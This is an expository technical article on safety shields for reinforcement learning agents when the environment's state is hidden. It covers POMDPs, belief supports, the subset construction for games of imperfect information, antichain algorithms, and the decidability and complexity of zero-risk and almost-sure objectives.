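# Shielding reinforcement learning agents under partial observability

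## What a shield does, and what changes when the agent cannot see the state

Shielding keeps a learning agent safe by blocking unsafe actions before the agent can take them. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It chooses an action, the environment changes, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A shield is a second program, which engineers compute from a model of the environment. At each step, it allows only actions after which a stated safety requirement can still be met. Early shields for learning agents relied on direct access to the current state of the environment. A robot with a noisy position sensor lacks that access, as does a car whose view is blocked by a parked van. Shields for these agents use the same idea, but they need a richer model and more computation, and they sometimes provide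 a weaker guarantee.

### Shielding when the state is visible

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Earlier states and actions do not affect this probability. The agent looks for the policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

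Reinforcement learning does not by itself keep an agent from harm. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and many algorithms choose almost at random at the start. As Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, such an agent will inevitably pick actions that can hurt it or its surroundings. This is why typical applications are games or tasks with a good simulator. Penalizing accidents is only a partial solution, since the agent usually has to have an accident before it can learn from the penalty. Even after training, according to the overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that makes the best decisions its knowledge allows may still choose an unsafe action.

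In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues add a shield to this loop. They start from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. They translate the specification into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. The abstraction is a coarse, finite description of how the environment can respond to each action, without probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do.

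Both descriptions together define a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment moves, then the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if the play never reaches an error state. Treating the environment as an opponent is pessimistic, but the result then holds whatever the environment does.

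The algorithm works backwards from the set of unsafe states. It repeatedly adds every state in which, for each action of the agent, the environment has some reply that leads into the set. It stops when the set no longer grows, which takes time linear in the size of the game graph. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever. An action is safe if it keeps the agent in the winning region no matter how the environment replies, and in each state the shield allows exactly the safe actions.

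Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres as their running example. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 flow out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, a limit that comes from the backward computation and not from the specification. Three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could bring the tank to 100.

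A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-posed shielding also works for a trained policy that won't be retrained. If it is used during training, the designer must decide what reward to record for an action that the agent chose but never executed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider using either a penalty or the reward of the substitute action. With either choice, the learned policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

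They prove that the shield is correct, meaning that the run never violates the specification and the agent always has at least one allowed action. They also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. In their driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. Building the model has since become easier, at least for small simulated worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool chain that generates the model from a grid world with a single function call and computes the shield once, before training starts.

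A shield is correct only relative to its model. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Shielding also assumes that the shield can read the current state, as one of the 2017 experiments illustrates. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and receives only the pixels on the screen, but Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield's inputs, including the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of rescued divers, from the simulator's internal state. Outside a simulator, a shield often has no such access to the state.

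### A robot that cannot tell L from R

A small example shows the difficulty. A robot stands in the dark at one of two positions, L or R, and does not know which. It has four actions.

| Action | If the robot is at L | If the robot is at R | What the robot observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | falls | reaches the goal | the fall or the goal |
| right | reaches the goal | falls | the fall or the goal |
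| stay | remains at L | remains at R | nothing new |
| look | remains at L | remains at R | its position |

If the state were visible, the shield would be a simple table with one row per state. At L it would allow right, stay and look, and at R it would allow left, stay and look. But the robot in the dark cannot tell which row applies. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) defines a shield for perfect perception as a function from states to sets of actions, while a shield for imperfect perception has to map the agent's full history of actions and observations to a set of actions.

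A cautious way to adapt the table is to allow only the actions that both rows allow. That leaves stay and look, which is harmless in this case. The robot could instead use the row for the more probable position, but at even odds neither position is more probable, and at odds of nine to one the robot falls once in ten attempts. Allowing every action that either row allows is worse, because it permits both left and right.

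The cautious patch fails when the robot has to plan ahead. Suppose the robot starts in a room above, with a hatch that drops it at L or R at random, and once down there it can neither stay nor look to see where it is. If the state were visible, the hatch would be safe, since L and R each have a safe move. When the state is hidden, the shield allows no action after the drop, because the only safe move is "right" at L and "left" at R. The shield should have blocked the hatch, and no filtering of the visible-state table at L or R can repair that error. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) note more generally, in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, that when the state is hidden, policies that succeed from single states need not combine into one policy that succeeds from all of them. Here "go right" succeeds from L and "go left" succeeds from R, but a robot that has seen the same things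 in both places has to behave the same way in both.

### History, belief and belief support

The standard model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) popularized a form of it in artificial intelligence that adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. The dependence on the action matters for the robot because look and stay leave it in the same place and differ only in what it observes. Some later work, including that of Junges and colleagues, instead gives each state one fixed observation. The two forms are interchangeable if extra states are allowed, such as a separate copy of L for "at L, just after looking". In either form, different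 states can produce the same observation, which is called aliasing.

The agent can base its choices only on its history, the sequence a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, … of past actions and observations. A policy for a POMDP is therefore observation-based, meaning that it gives each action the same probability whenever two runs have the same history, even if their hidden states differ. Histories grow without limit, so most methods compress them.

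One way to compress a history is the belief, the probability b(s) of each state s given that history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor O then weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the robot starts with b(L) = b(R) = 0.5, looks, and observes "L", the product is 1 · 0.5 for L and 0 · 0.5 for R. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives b′(L) = 1.

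The belief usually changes more slowly. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third; the other three cells look alike. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. An agent that starts with equal probability in cells 1, 2 and 4, steps east and does not see the goal has belief 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 in those cells. After another step east without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. The most probable state alone is a poorer summary, because an agent that keeps only "cell 4" no longer represents the chance that it is elsewhere and so has no reason to check.

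Many safety questions need less than the belief. The belief support B is the set of states with positive probability, in other words the states that are still possible given the history. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write its update as a set. With observations that may depend on the action, it reads:

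B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

This formula depends only on which probabilities are zero. Tracking the belief support therefore requires the graph of the POMDP, which shows which transitions can happen and which observations can occur in each state, but not the probability values. In the corridor, the support is {1, 2, 4} at the start and after both steps, although the belief has shifted a long way towards cell 4. For the robot, the support is {L, R} until it looks, no matter how many times it stays, and looking reduces the support to {L} or {R}.

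### What the shield has to enforce

Two kinds of requirement recur in the literature on shielding POMDPs. An avoid specification names a set of bad states and requires the probability of ever entering them to be zero. A reach-avoid specification adds a set of goal states that the agent must reach almost surely, meaning with probability one. This is slightly weaker than reaching a goal in every possible run. If the robot's look failed half the time and showed nothing, every look could fail in an endless run, but that run has probability zero, so the specification could still be met. A policy is winning from a belief if it meets the specification from that belief, and a belief is winning if some policy is winning from it.

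If the robot believes with probability p that it is in L, moving left causes a fall with probability p and moving right causes one with probability 1 − p. As long as both positions are possible, both probabilities are greater than zero, so either move violates the avoid specification, whether p is 0.5 or 0.999. Junges and colleagues state the general result that if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning for a reach-avoid specification or neither is. Staying is safe but never reaches the goal. Looking and then moving away from the edge is safe and reaches the goal, as solving the example as a game confirms.

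The winning region can therefore be a set of belief supports instead of the set of states used when the state was visible. The shield becomes a permissive policy, a rule that gives a set of allowed actions for each support. An action is allowed in a support B if every support that can follow it, whatever the agent observes next, is in the winning region. In the hatch example, the support after the drop is {L, R}, which is not winning if the robot can neither stay nor look, so the shield blocks the hatch before the robot drops. The drawback is that n states have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and deciding whether a belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete.

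The shield depends only on the graph, so it stays valid if the model has the right transitions but the wrong probabilities for them. For an avoid specification, Carr and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model with extra transitions also yields a valid shield, though it may block more than it has to. A missing transition can make the shield unsafe. If the model leaves out the fall to the left of L, for example, the shield will permit that move. For reach-avoid specifications, their theorem requires the transitions to match exactly, because an extra transition could make the goal look reachable when it is not.

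### Three kinds of guarantee

Now suppose that the robot's look shows the wrong position once in a hundred times. If the robot starts from even odds and sees "L", its belief in L is 0.99, and moving right carries a risk of 0.01. Whether a shield should allow that move depends on what its designers want to guarantee.

If they want no harm ever, the shield must block the move, since R is still possible. Classical shields offer this guarantee. When the state is visible, they also offer a strong form of permissiveness, meaning that they never block an agent that already behaves safely, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) recall in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

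They may accept a bounded probability of harm. With a risk threshold of 0.05 for this one step, the robot may go right. It matters whether the threshold covers one step or the whole run, because small risks at each step can add up. Heck and colleagues consider the whole run and prove that no shield can in general both keep the probability of harm below a threshold and leave every sufficiently safe policy unchanged. This difficulty exists even when the state is fully visible.

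Shields may instead guarantee bounded harm provided that an estimated model is right. The error rate of one in a hundred is typically estimated from a finite set of labelled test cases. If the true rate is one in ten, the move to the right carries a risk of 0.1, and the threshold of 0.05 fails to limit the risk. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use an interval for each probability in the perception model, which gives the probability of each perception output for each true state. Their guarantee covers a finite number of steps. With high probability over the data, the true rates lie inside the intervals, and if they do, every action that the shield admits meets a stated lower bound on safety.

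## 1984 to 2007: games of imperfect information and the subset construction

A shield that guarantees no harm must work whatever the environment does, so its designer can treat the environment as an opponent in a game. Computer scientists analysed such games with hidden information decades before anyone shielded a learning agent. Jones (1977), in *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information*, compared two versions of a simple game played with one token on a graph. Polynomial time is enough to analyse the game if the players can see the token, but the blindfold version requires polynomial space, which probably makes it much harder.

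Reif's *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984) studied games in which each player keeps part of the position private. Reif gave asymptotically optimal algorithms for deciding who wins games whose positions fit in bounded memory, and showed that the hardest of these games take doubly exponential time. One exponential arises because a short description can stand for exponentially many positions, and the other because a player who cannot see the whole position has to reason about sets of positions. For safety objectives, Reif used a subset construction, which turns a game with hidden information into an ordinary game played on sets of states.

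In *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007), Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues extended the subset construction to all omega-regular objectives, which include safety, reaching a goal, and requirements such as returning to a charger again and again. They also showed how to solve the game without building the whole construction, and gave what they believed to be the first algorithm for winning these games with probability one.

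### The rules of the game

The game has a finite set of states, including an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a list of transitions. In each round, the controller, which represents the agent together with its shield, picks an action. The adversary then picks a next state that the transitions allow, and the controller sees only that state's observation. As in a POMDP, the controller must act the same way after histories it cannot tell apart. Its policy is surely winning if every run possible under the policy meets the objective.

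The game contains no probabilities. A designer converts a POMDP into such a game by keeping every transition that has positive probability and letting the adversary choose among them. The adversary sees the true state and may know the controller's policy in advance. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that if some adversary can defeat a policy, so can one that uses only the current state, the latest action and the number of rounds played.

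Each state has exactly one observation, but the model can still represent noisy sensors. *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information* (De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, 2006) gives the example of a thermometer that returns a whole number and errs by less than one degree, so at 20.5 degrees it may show 20 or 21. In the paper's version of the game, the adversary chooses the reading as well as the state. A designer can convert such a game to the simpler form by making each pair of a state and a possible reading a separate state.

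In this form, the robot in the dark needs six states: L and R, L⁺ and R⁺ (the same positions just after a look), the goal G, and the fall F. L and R share the observation "dark", and each of the other four states has its own observation. Every action in G leads back to G, and every action in F leads back to F.

### From hidden states to visible sets

The literature on games calls the belief support the controller's knowledge and often writes it as K. In this notation, the update after action a and observation o is

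K′ = Post(K, a) ∩ γ(o)

Here Post(K, a) contains every state reachable in one step from a state in K under action a, and γ(o) contains every state whose observation is o. If the robot has support {L, R} and looks, Post gives {L⁺, R⁺}. If it then receives the observation of R⁺, the new support is K′ = {R⁺}.

The subset construction turns this tracking into a new game whose states are the non-empty sets of states of the original game. The new game starts from the set that contains only the original initial state. To find the moves from a set K under action a, the algorithm computes Post(K, a) and splits the result by observation. Each non-empty part is a possible next state. The adversary now picks the observation the controller receives instead of a hidden state, and that observation determines the next set. The controller always knows its own support, so the new game has perfect information.

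For the robot, the construction gives this table of moves:

| Support | left | right | stay | look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | {F} or {G} | {F} or {G} | {L, R} | {L⁺} or {R⁺} |
| {L} | {F} | {G} | {L} | {L⁺} |
| {L⁺} | {F} | {G} | {L} | {L⁺} |
| {R} | {G} | {F} | {R} | {R⁺} |
| {R⁺} | {G} | {F} | {R} | {R⁺} |
| {G} | {G} | {G} | {G} | {G} |
| {F} | {F} | {F} | {F} | {F} |

Only seven of the 63 non-empty subsets of the six states appear here. Every support that can arise contains only states consistent with the last observation, so good sensors keep the construction small. In the worst case, the new game is exponentially larger than the original.

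### Why winning carries over

The construction is useful because the controller can surely win the original game exactly when it can surely win the game on sets. The two directions of this equivalence require separate proofs.

Suppose first that the controller has a winning policy for the game on sets. In the original game, it tracks its support and plays the action the policy prescribes for that support. If some run violated the objective, the supports along that run would form a legal play of the game on sets, with the same observations. That play would also violate the objective, contradicting the assumption that the policy wins.

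Now suppose the controller has a winning policy for the original game. A play of the game on sets determines a sequence of observations, so the controller can copy the action that its policy takes after those observations. If this produced a losing play on sets, the original game would also have a losing run consistent with the policy, which contradicts the assumption that the policy wins. For a finite play, this run exists because every state in the final support is the end of some run with the same history. Reif needed only this case, because a safety violation always occurs after finitely many steps. Other objectives require an infinite run, which Chatterjee and colleagues obtain from König's lemma. Their graph of all the states in the successive supports and the transitions between them is infinite, but each state has only finitely many successors, so the graph contains an infinite path.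 That path is a losing run of the original game.

Both arguments assume that the objective is visible, meaning that the sequence of actions and observations determines whether a run meets it. Suppose states x and y give the same observation and the objective is to visit x infinitely often. If the support remains {x, y} throughout a play, the actual run may stay at x forever or never visit x. The winner then can't be determined from the game on sets, and solving the original game requires more involved methods.

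This condition is easy to meet when the objective is to avoid bad states or reach goal states. Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Strategy Construction for Parity Games with Imperfect Information*, note that a designer can give these states their own observations. Making a fall observable gives a controller with a safe policy no extra information, because observing no fall shows only that it has not fallen, and the policy already rules out falling.

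### Computing the shield

With everything visible, the backward computation from the shields of 2017 applies again, this time to sets. The algorithm starts with W₀, the collection of all supports that contain no bad state. It then repeats one step:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { K in Wᵢ : for some action a, every successor of K under a is in Wᵢ }

The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining collection W is the winning region for the avoid specification, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are guaranteed to keep the support in W.

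For the robot, W₀ contains every support in the table except {F}. All six have a harmless action, so the first round removes nothing. In {L, R}, both left and right have {F} as a possible successor, which leaves stay and look. After a look, the shield also allows the move away from the edge. Taking actions away from the robot changes the result:

| Support | All four actions | Without look | Without look and stay |
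|---|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | stay, look | stay | removed |
| {L} | right, stay, look | right, stay | right |
| {R} | left, stay, look | left, stay | left |
| {L⁺} | right, stay, look | cannot occur | cannot occur |
| {R⁺} | left, stay, look | cannot occur | cannot occur |
| {G} | everything | everything | everything |

If the look action is unavailable, the robot can stay safe only by standing still. If stay is also unavailable, both L and R may cause a fall, so the first round removes this support. The robot faces this situation below the hatch, so the shield blocks the hatch. If the robot can also wait in the room above, the room stays in the collection. If the hatch were the only action there, the second round would remove the room too, and no shield could keep the robot safe from there.

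A similar computation determines whether the robot can surely reach the goal, but here the collection grows instead of shrinking. It starts with {G} and repeatedly adds every support from which some action leads only to supports already in the collection. The first round adds {L} and {L⁺}, from which right leads to {G}, and {R} and {R⁺}, from which left does. The second adds {L, R}, because look leads only to supports now in the collection. The robot can therefore reach the goal safely in two steps. Without look, the computation never adds {L, R}, since staying leads back to {L, R} and either move may lead to {F}.

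### Why no safe shield can allow more

The shield is safe because the support never leaves W, and no support in W contains a bad state. It also never gets stuck, since each support in W has at least one allowed action.

It also blocks an action only when it must. Suppose it blocks action a in K. Then some observation after a leads to a support outside W. If the algorithm left that support out at the start, the support contains a bad state, and the system may already be in that state. If the algorithm removed the support in a later round, every action there has a successor that was discarded earlier. The adversary can keep choosing such successors until the support contains a bad state. Any shield that allowed a would therefore sometimes let the agent into a bad state or get stuck.

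Kuijper and van de Pol (2009), in *Computing Weakest Strategies for Safety Games of Imperfect Information*, reach this conclusion differently, by merging safe policies. Each policy gives a set of allowed actions for every support, and merging two policies allows every action that either one allows. The merged policy is still safe, since each action leads only to supports from which at least one of the two can continue. There are finitely many policies of this kind, so merging all the safe ones gives a single most permissive safe policy. The merger works because both policies are safe for the same support, whereas merging the visible-state rows for L and R failed because each row is safe for only one of the two positions.

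They call the result the weakest strategy and propose using it to monitor software or users whose safety nobody can fully guarantee. Such a monitor is effectively a shield under partial observability, proposed eight years before the first shields for reinforcement learning.

One of their examples shows how hidden information can make a shield more restrictive. Two players each choose a side of a penny in every round, and the safety player loses if both choose heads. The opponent may not choose heads twice in a row. If the safety player can see the opponent's coin after each round, she must choose tails until the opponent shows heads, and can then choose either side in the next round. If she can't see the coin, she never knows when heads is safe, so her shield allows only tails in every round.

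Objectives that involve reaching a goal generally have no most permissive policy. The robot can stay a thousand or a million times before it looks and still reach the goal. A policy that allowed all of these delays would also allow the robot to stay forever.

### Storing only the largest sets

If the controller can win with support K, it can also win with any smaller support inside K, because it knows more and can still act as it would have with K. A winning region therefore contains all non-empty subsets of its members, so an algorithm needs to store only the largest ones. These form an antichain, a collection of sets none of which contains another.

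In the robot's game, the antichain can consist of the single set {L, R, L⁺, R⁺, G}, which contains every state except the fall, F. Staying is safe in all five states, so all 31 non-empty subsets are safe. The shield loses no detail by storing only this set. To check an action, it computes the possible new supports and tests whether each is a subset of the stored set. Moving left from {L, R} may give {F}, which is not a subset, so the shield blocks that move.

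The backward step also works directly on antichains. Given an antichain q, the algorithm finds the largest sets K for which a single action guarantees that the new support lies inside some member of q, whatever the observation. De Wulf and colleagues proposed this method for safety objectives in 2006, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended it to omega-regular objectives in 2007.

The saving can be exponential. Berwanger and colleagues describe a family of games with two rows of k states, in which the controller learns nothing new until it reaches the end of a row. The full subset construction produces on the order of 2ᵏ supports, about a million for k = 20, while the antichain computation finishes after k rounds and never stores more than one set. But the general problem remains hard even with antichains, since deciding games of imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete. Berwanger and colleagues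 also proved that, even for a single backward step, it is NP-hard to decide whether the result contains a set of at least a given size.

Measurements on small games are mixed. Kuijper and van de Pol compared their antichain algorithm, CEDAR, with a forward search through the subset construction on 18 random safety games. They counted operations, meaning computations of a set's successors or predecessors. CEDAR needed fewer operations in seven of the nine games built from four interacting components, but in only four of the nine games with one unstructured graph of 32 states. In one of these unstructured games, CEDAR used 18 operations and the forward search used 327. In another, CEDAR used 207 and the forward search used 11. CEDAR's antichains never held more than 14 entries, while the forward search explored up to 105 supports. The two methods don't compute quite the same thing, because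 CEDAR, unlike the forward search, also covers supports that never arise from the initial state.

Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Alpaga* (2009), presented a solver for objectives much more general than safety. In their tests the following year, Alpaga took 0.6 seconds on a safety game with 22 states and 14 observations. The game came from a program that must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock but cannot see whether the lock is held. Earlier researchers had repaired the same program by solving the game with the lock visible and keeping only the choices that work whether or not it is held. Berwanger and colleagues point out that this method can miss a solution, as can the cautious patch for the robot. A mutual-exclusion protocol with 50 states took 57.7 seconds, and a toy game with only 11 states but a much more complicated objective took 579 seconds. These run times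 suggest that the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, and the games are far smaller than most learning tasks.

### Why even safety needs memory

When the state is hidden, a shield cannot simply replace the visible-state table with one that has a row for each observation. De Wulf and colleagues show this with a game in which the controller acts in three states:

| State | Safe action | Next state | Possible observations |
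|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 or 3 | x or y |
| 2 | b | 1 | x |
| 3 | a | 1 | y |

The wrong action leads to a bad state. After observation x, the state may be 1 or 2, which need different actions, so no rule based on the latest observation alone is safe. But the game starts in state 2 or 3 and returns to state 1 in every second round, so a controller that tracks its position in this cycle can always choose the right action.

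The antichain computation derives this automatically. It begins with the set {1, 2, 3}. The next round splits it into {2}, where b is safe, and {1, 3}, where a is safe. The round after that splits {1, 3}, because playing a there and then observing x leaves {1, 2}, which is not a subset of either stored set. The result is {1}, {2} and {3}, and the following round changes nothing. To stay safe, the controller must know the exact state at every step, which it can determine from its memory of past observations.

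In general, the memory a shield needs is the current support, which it updates after each observation. De Wulf and colleagues also solved a more concrete case, a cooling system with a slow and a fast mode. The controller cannot observe the mode, only whether the temperature is high or low. If the first two readings are high, the mode is slow. If the first is high and the second is low, the mode is fast. The controller must remember the mode because stopping the cooling requires a different action at a different temperature in each.

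For safety, the controller needs only one memory entry for each set in the antichain. Reaching a goal can require far more memory. Berwanger and colleagues construct a game in which the adversary secretly places the controller in one of several loops, whose lengths are different prime numbers. The controller sees nothing and can leave only from the last state of its loop, so it has to count until it would be at the last state whichever loop it is in. With loops of lengths 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, there are 28 loop states, but the controller has to count to 2,310.

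### Sure and almost-sure winning

A policy wins the game only if it succeeds in every possible run, while specifications for POMDPs usually require success with probability one. For safety, the two requirements are equivalent. Any run that enters a bad state does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so that sequence of steps also has positive probability. A policy with zero probability of entering a bad state therefore has no possible run that enters one. So a shield computed against an adversary, in a model without probabilities, is also exact for an avoid specification in a POMDP.

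Reaching a goal is different because the controller may need to act randomly. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the adversary chooses one of two states that look the same to the controller. Action a leads towards the goal in one state, and action b does in the other. The wrong action leads back to the start, where the adversary chooses again. If the controller follows a fixed rule, the adversary can predict its action and always choose the state where that action is wrong, so the controller cannot surely win. If the controller picks its action by flipping a fair coin, it is right with probability one half, whatever the adversary does. The probability of failing ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the probability of failing forever is zero. The controller therefore wins almost surely, although an endless run of wrong guesses remains possible.

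The subset construction alone cannot find such policies, because it does not record which state the adversary chose. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore work with pairs of a support and the true state inside it. The controller sees only the support, so it must treat all pairs with the same support alike. Their algorithm keeps a collection of pairs that may still be winning, and allows an action in a support only if the action stays within the collection from every state in that support. It then builds a second set, starting from the goal and adding each pair that has at least one allowed action leading closer. If any pairs in the collection are never added, the algorithm discards them and starts again with the smaller collection.

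The resulting policy chooses uniformly at random among all allowed actions, so it works without identifying which of them lead closer to the goal. With m actions, it picks a helpful one with probability at least 1/m in each round, and none of the others can take it out of the winning region. In a game with z winning pairs, it reaches the goal within z rounds with probability at least (1/m)ᶻ. This bound may be tiny, but it holds for every block of z rounds, so the probability of never reaching the goal is zero.

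The environment in a POMDP is random, so modeling it as an adversary is too pessimistic when the robot must reach a goal. An adversary could make every one of the robot's unreliable looks fail, but if failures are random, a look almost surely succeeds eventually. The winning region of the adversarial game can therefore be too small for a reach-avoid specification.

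## What can be decided about safety in a POMDP

Unlike the games of imperfect information, a POMDP assigns a probability to every transition and observation. A shield's designer can therefore ask whether the agent can keep the probability of harm below, say, 5%, as well as whether it can avoid harm altogether. For any finite POMDP, an algorithm can determine whether zero risk is achievable, although this may take exponential time. Whether the agent can stay below a given positive risk forever is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every POMDP, however long it runs.

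### Why zero risk depends only on the support

Even a POMDP with two states has infinitely many beliefs, but as Junges and colleagues observed, beliefs with the same support win or lose together. To see why, take an avoid specification, fix a policy and let h(s) be the probability that the agent ever enters a bad state if it starts in s and follows this policy. From belief b, the total risk is

Σₛ b(s) · h(s)

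No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when h(s) = 0 for every state with b(s) > 0. This condition depends only on the belief's support, so a policy that has no risk when started from one belief also has no risk when started from any other belief with the same support. The same argument applies to reach-avoid specifications if h(s) is redefined as the probability of entering a bad state or never reaching the goal.

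The support of a belief is not enough to decide safety when the risk threshold is positive. For the robot in the dark, moving left carries a risk of b(L). With a threshold of 0.05, the move is acceptable at b(L) = 0.04 and unacceptable at b(L) = 0.06, although the support is {L, R} in both cases.

For an avoid specification, accepting an arbitrarily small risk instead of none does not let a designer allow more. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol, 2011) proves this for agents that observe nothing. If sequences of actions can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, then some sequence has no risk. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) states a matching bound for POMDPs. If every policy has some risk, then that risk is always at least ν^(2ⁿ − 1), where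 n is the number of states and ν is the smallest positive probability in the model.

The exponent comes from the backward computation on supports. Each round before the last removes at least one of the 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so from any removed support the agent can reach a bad state within 2ⁿ − 1 steps, whatever it does. Each step on the way there has probability at least ν. With five states and ν = 0.1, the bound is 10⁻³¹, which is far too small to help with a realistic threshold.

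The robot whose look is wrong once in a hundred times, independently each time, can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one, but not exactly one. If L and R are equally likely at first, two readings of "L" make L 9,801 times as likely as R, so moving right carries a risk of 1 in 9,802. More looks reduce the risk further, but never to zero, because R remains in the support of the belief.

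### Exponential time and exponential memory

At zero risk, a finite graph of supports can therefore replace the infinite space of beliefs. The subset construction and the backward computation then solve the problem in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input size, which places it in the class EXPTIME.

If 40 states share one observation, they can form 2⁴⁰ − 1 supports, about 10¹². A table that uses one bit per support to record whether it is winning takes 137 gigabytes. For 50 states, it takes 141 terabytes. Sensors that distinguish more states greatly reduce the number of supports. If the 40 states fall into ten groups of four, each with its own observation, there are at most 10 · 15 = 150 supports.

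No algorithm can avoid exponential growth in every case, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete. It is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, and such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For safety, this follows from the hardness of the games, because a strategy has zero risk under random outcomes exactly when it is certain to succeed with an adversary choosing those outcomes. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) proved the same hardness for reaching a goal with probability one in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*.

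The hardness proofs make an agent with poor sensors carry out a long computation. They start from an alternating Turing machine, an abstract computer in which a player who wants the machine to accept makes some of the choices and an opponent makes the rest. Deciding whether the player can force acceptance is EXPTIME-complete if the machine's tape has polynomial length. In the game, the agent takes the player's part. A tape of m cells containing zeros and ones has 2ᵐ possible contents, too many to give each its own state.

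In the usual construction, the hidden state records just one tape cell, which the agent's opponent picks secretly at the start. At every step, the agent must announce the symbol under the machine's reading head. If the head is on the recorded cell and the announcement is wrong, the agent enters a bad state. Since the agent doesn't know which cell is recorded, any false announcement could lead to a bad state, and the agent can rule this out only by keeping track of the whole tape.

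Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger turn the game into a POMDP by replacing the opponent's choices with random ones. The machine also counts its steps, so that every run ends. If an opponent could defeat a policy, the random choices match that opponent's with some tiny positive probability, so the policy does not succeed with probability one.

The agent may also need exponential memory, even if it only has to stay safe. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a variant of the game with hidden loops of prime length. The loop is now chosen at random, and the agent has one action named after each loop, plus "exit". The action named after a loop is fatal in that loop's last state, while "exit" is fatal everywhere except in last states. After any step in a loop that isn't fatal, the agent returns to the visible start with probability one half.

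For example, loops of lengths 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 have 41 states in total. At the 30,030th position in a row without a return, the agent is in the last state of its loop, whichever loop that is, so "exit" is the only safe action. At every earlier position, "exit" would be fatal in at least one loop. A policy without risk therefore has to count to 30,030, even though the chance of staying in the loop that long is (1/2)^30,029. Even if it randomizes, a policy with fewer than 30,030 memory states has some chance of a fatal mistake after each return, and since the run never ends, it eventually makes one with probability one.

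### Four objectives

Avoiding bad states is one of four basic objectives that Chatterjee and colleagues classified in 2009. For each objective, they asked whether some policy meets it with probability one and whether some policy meets it with positive probability.

| Objective | Meaning | With probability one | With positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | never enter a bad state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
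| Reachability | visit a goal state at least once | EXPTIME-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Büchi | visit goal states again and again, forever | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| coBüchi | enter bad states only finitely often | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

The easy problem in the table is deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with positive probability. An agent that picks every action at random will follow any given path with positive probability, so it is enough to check whether the graph contains a path to the goal. This check is in NLOGSPACE, which lies within polynomial time.

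Staying safe with positive probability is harder, and the graph of supports can give the wrong answer. In an example from the same paper, the agent has no choices and moves from its start to state 1 or state 2, which look alike. State 2 is safe forever, while state 1 can lead to the bad state 3. The agent may land in state 2, so it has a positive chance of staying safe. But in the graph, {1, 2} leads either back to itself or to {3}. If each outcome has a fixed positive probability, the run eventually ends in {3}. The graph does not record that state 2 becomes more probable with each step that passes without harm.

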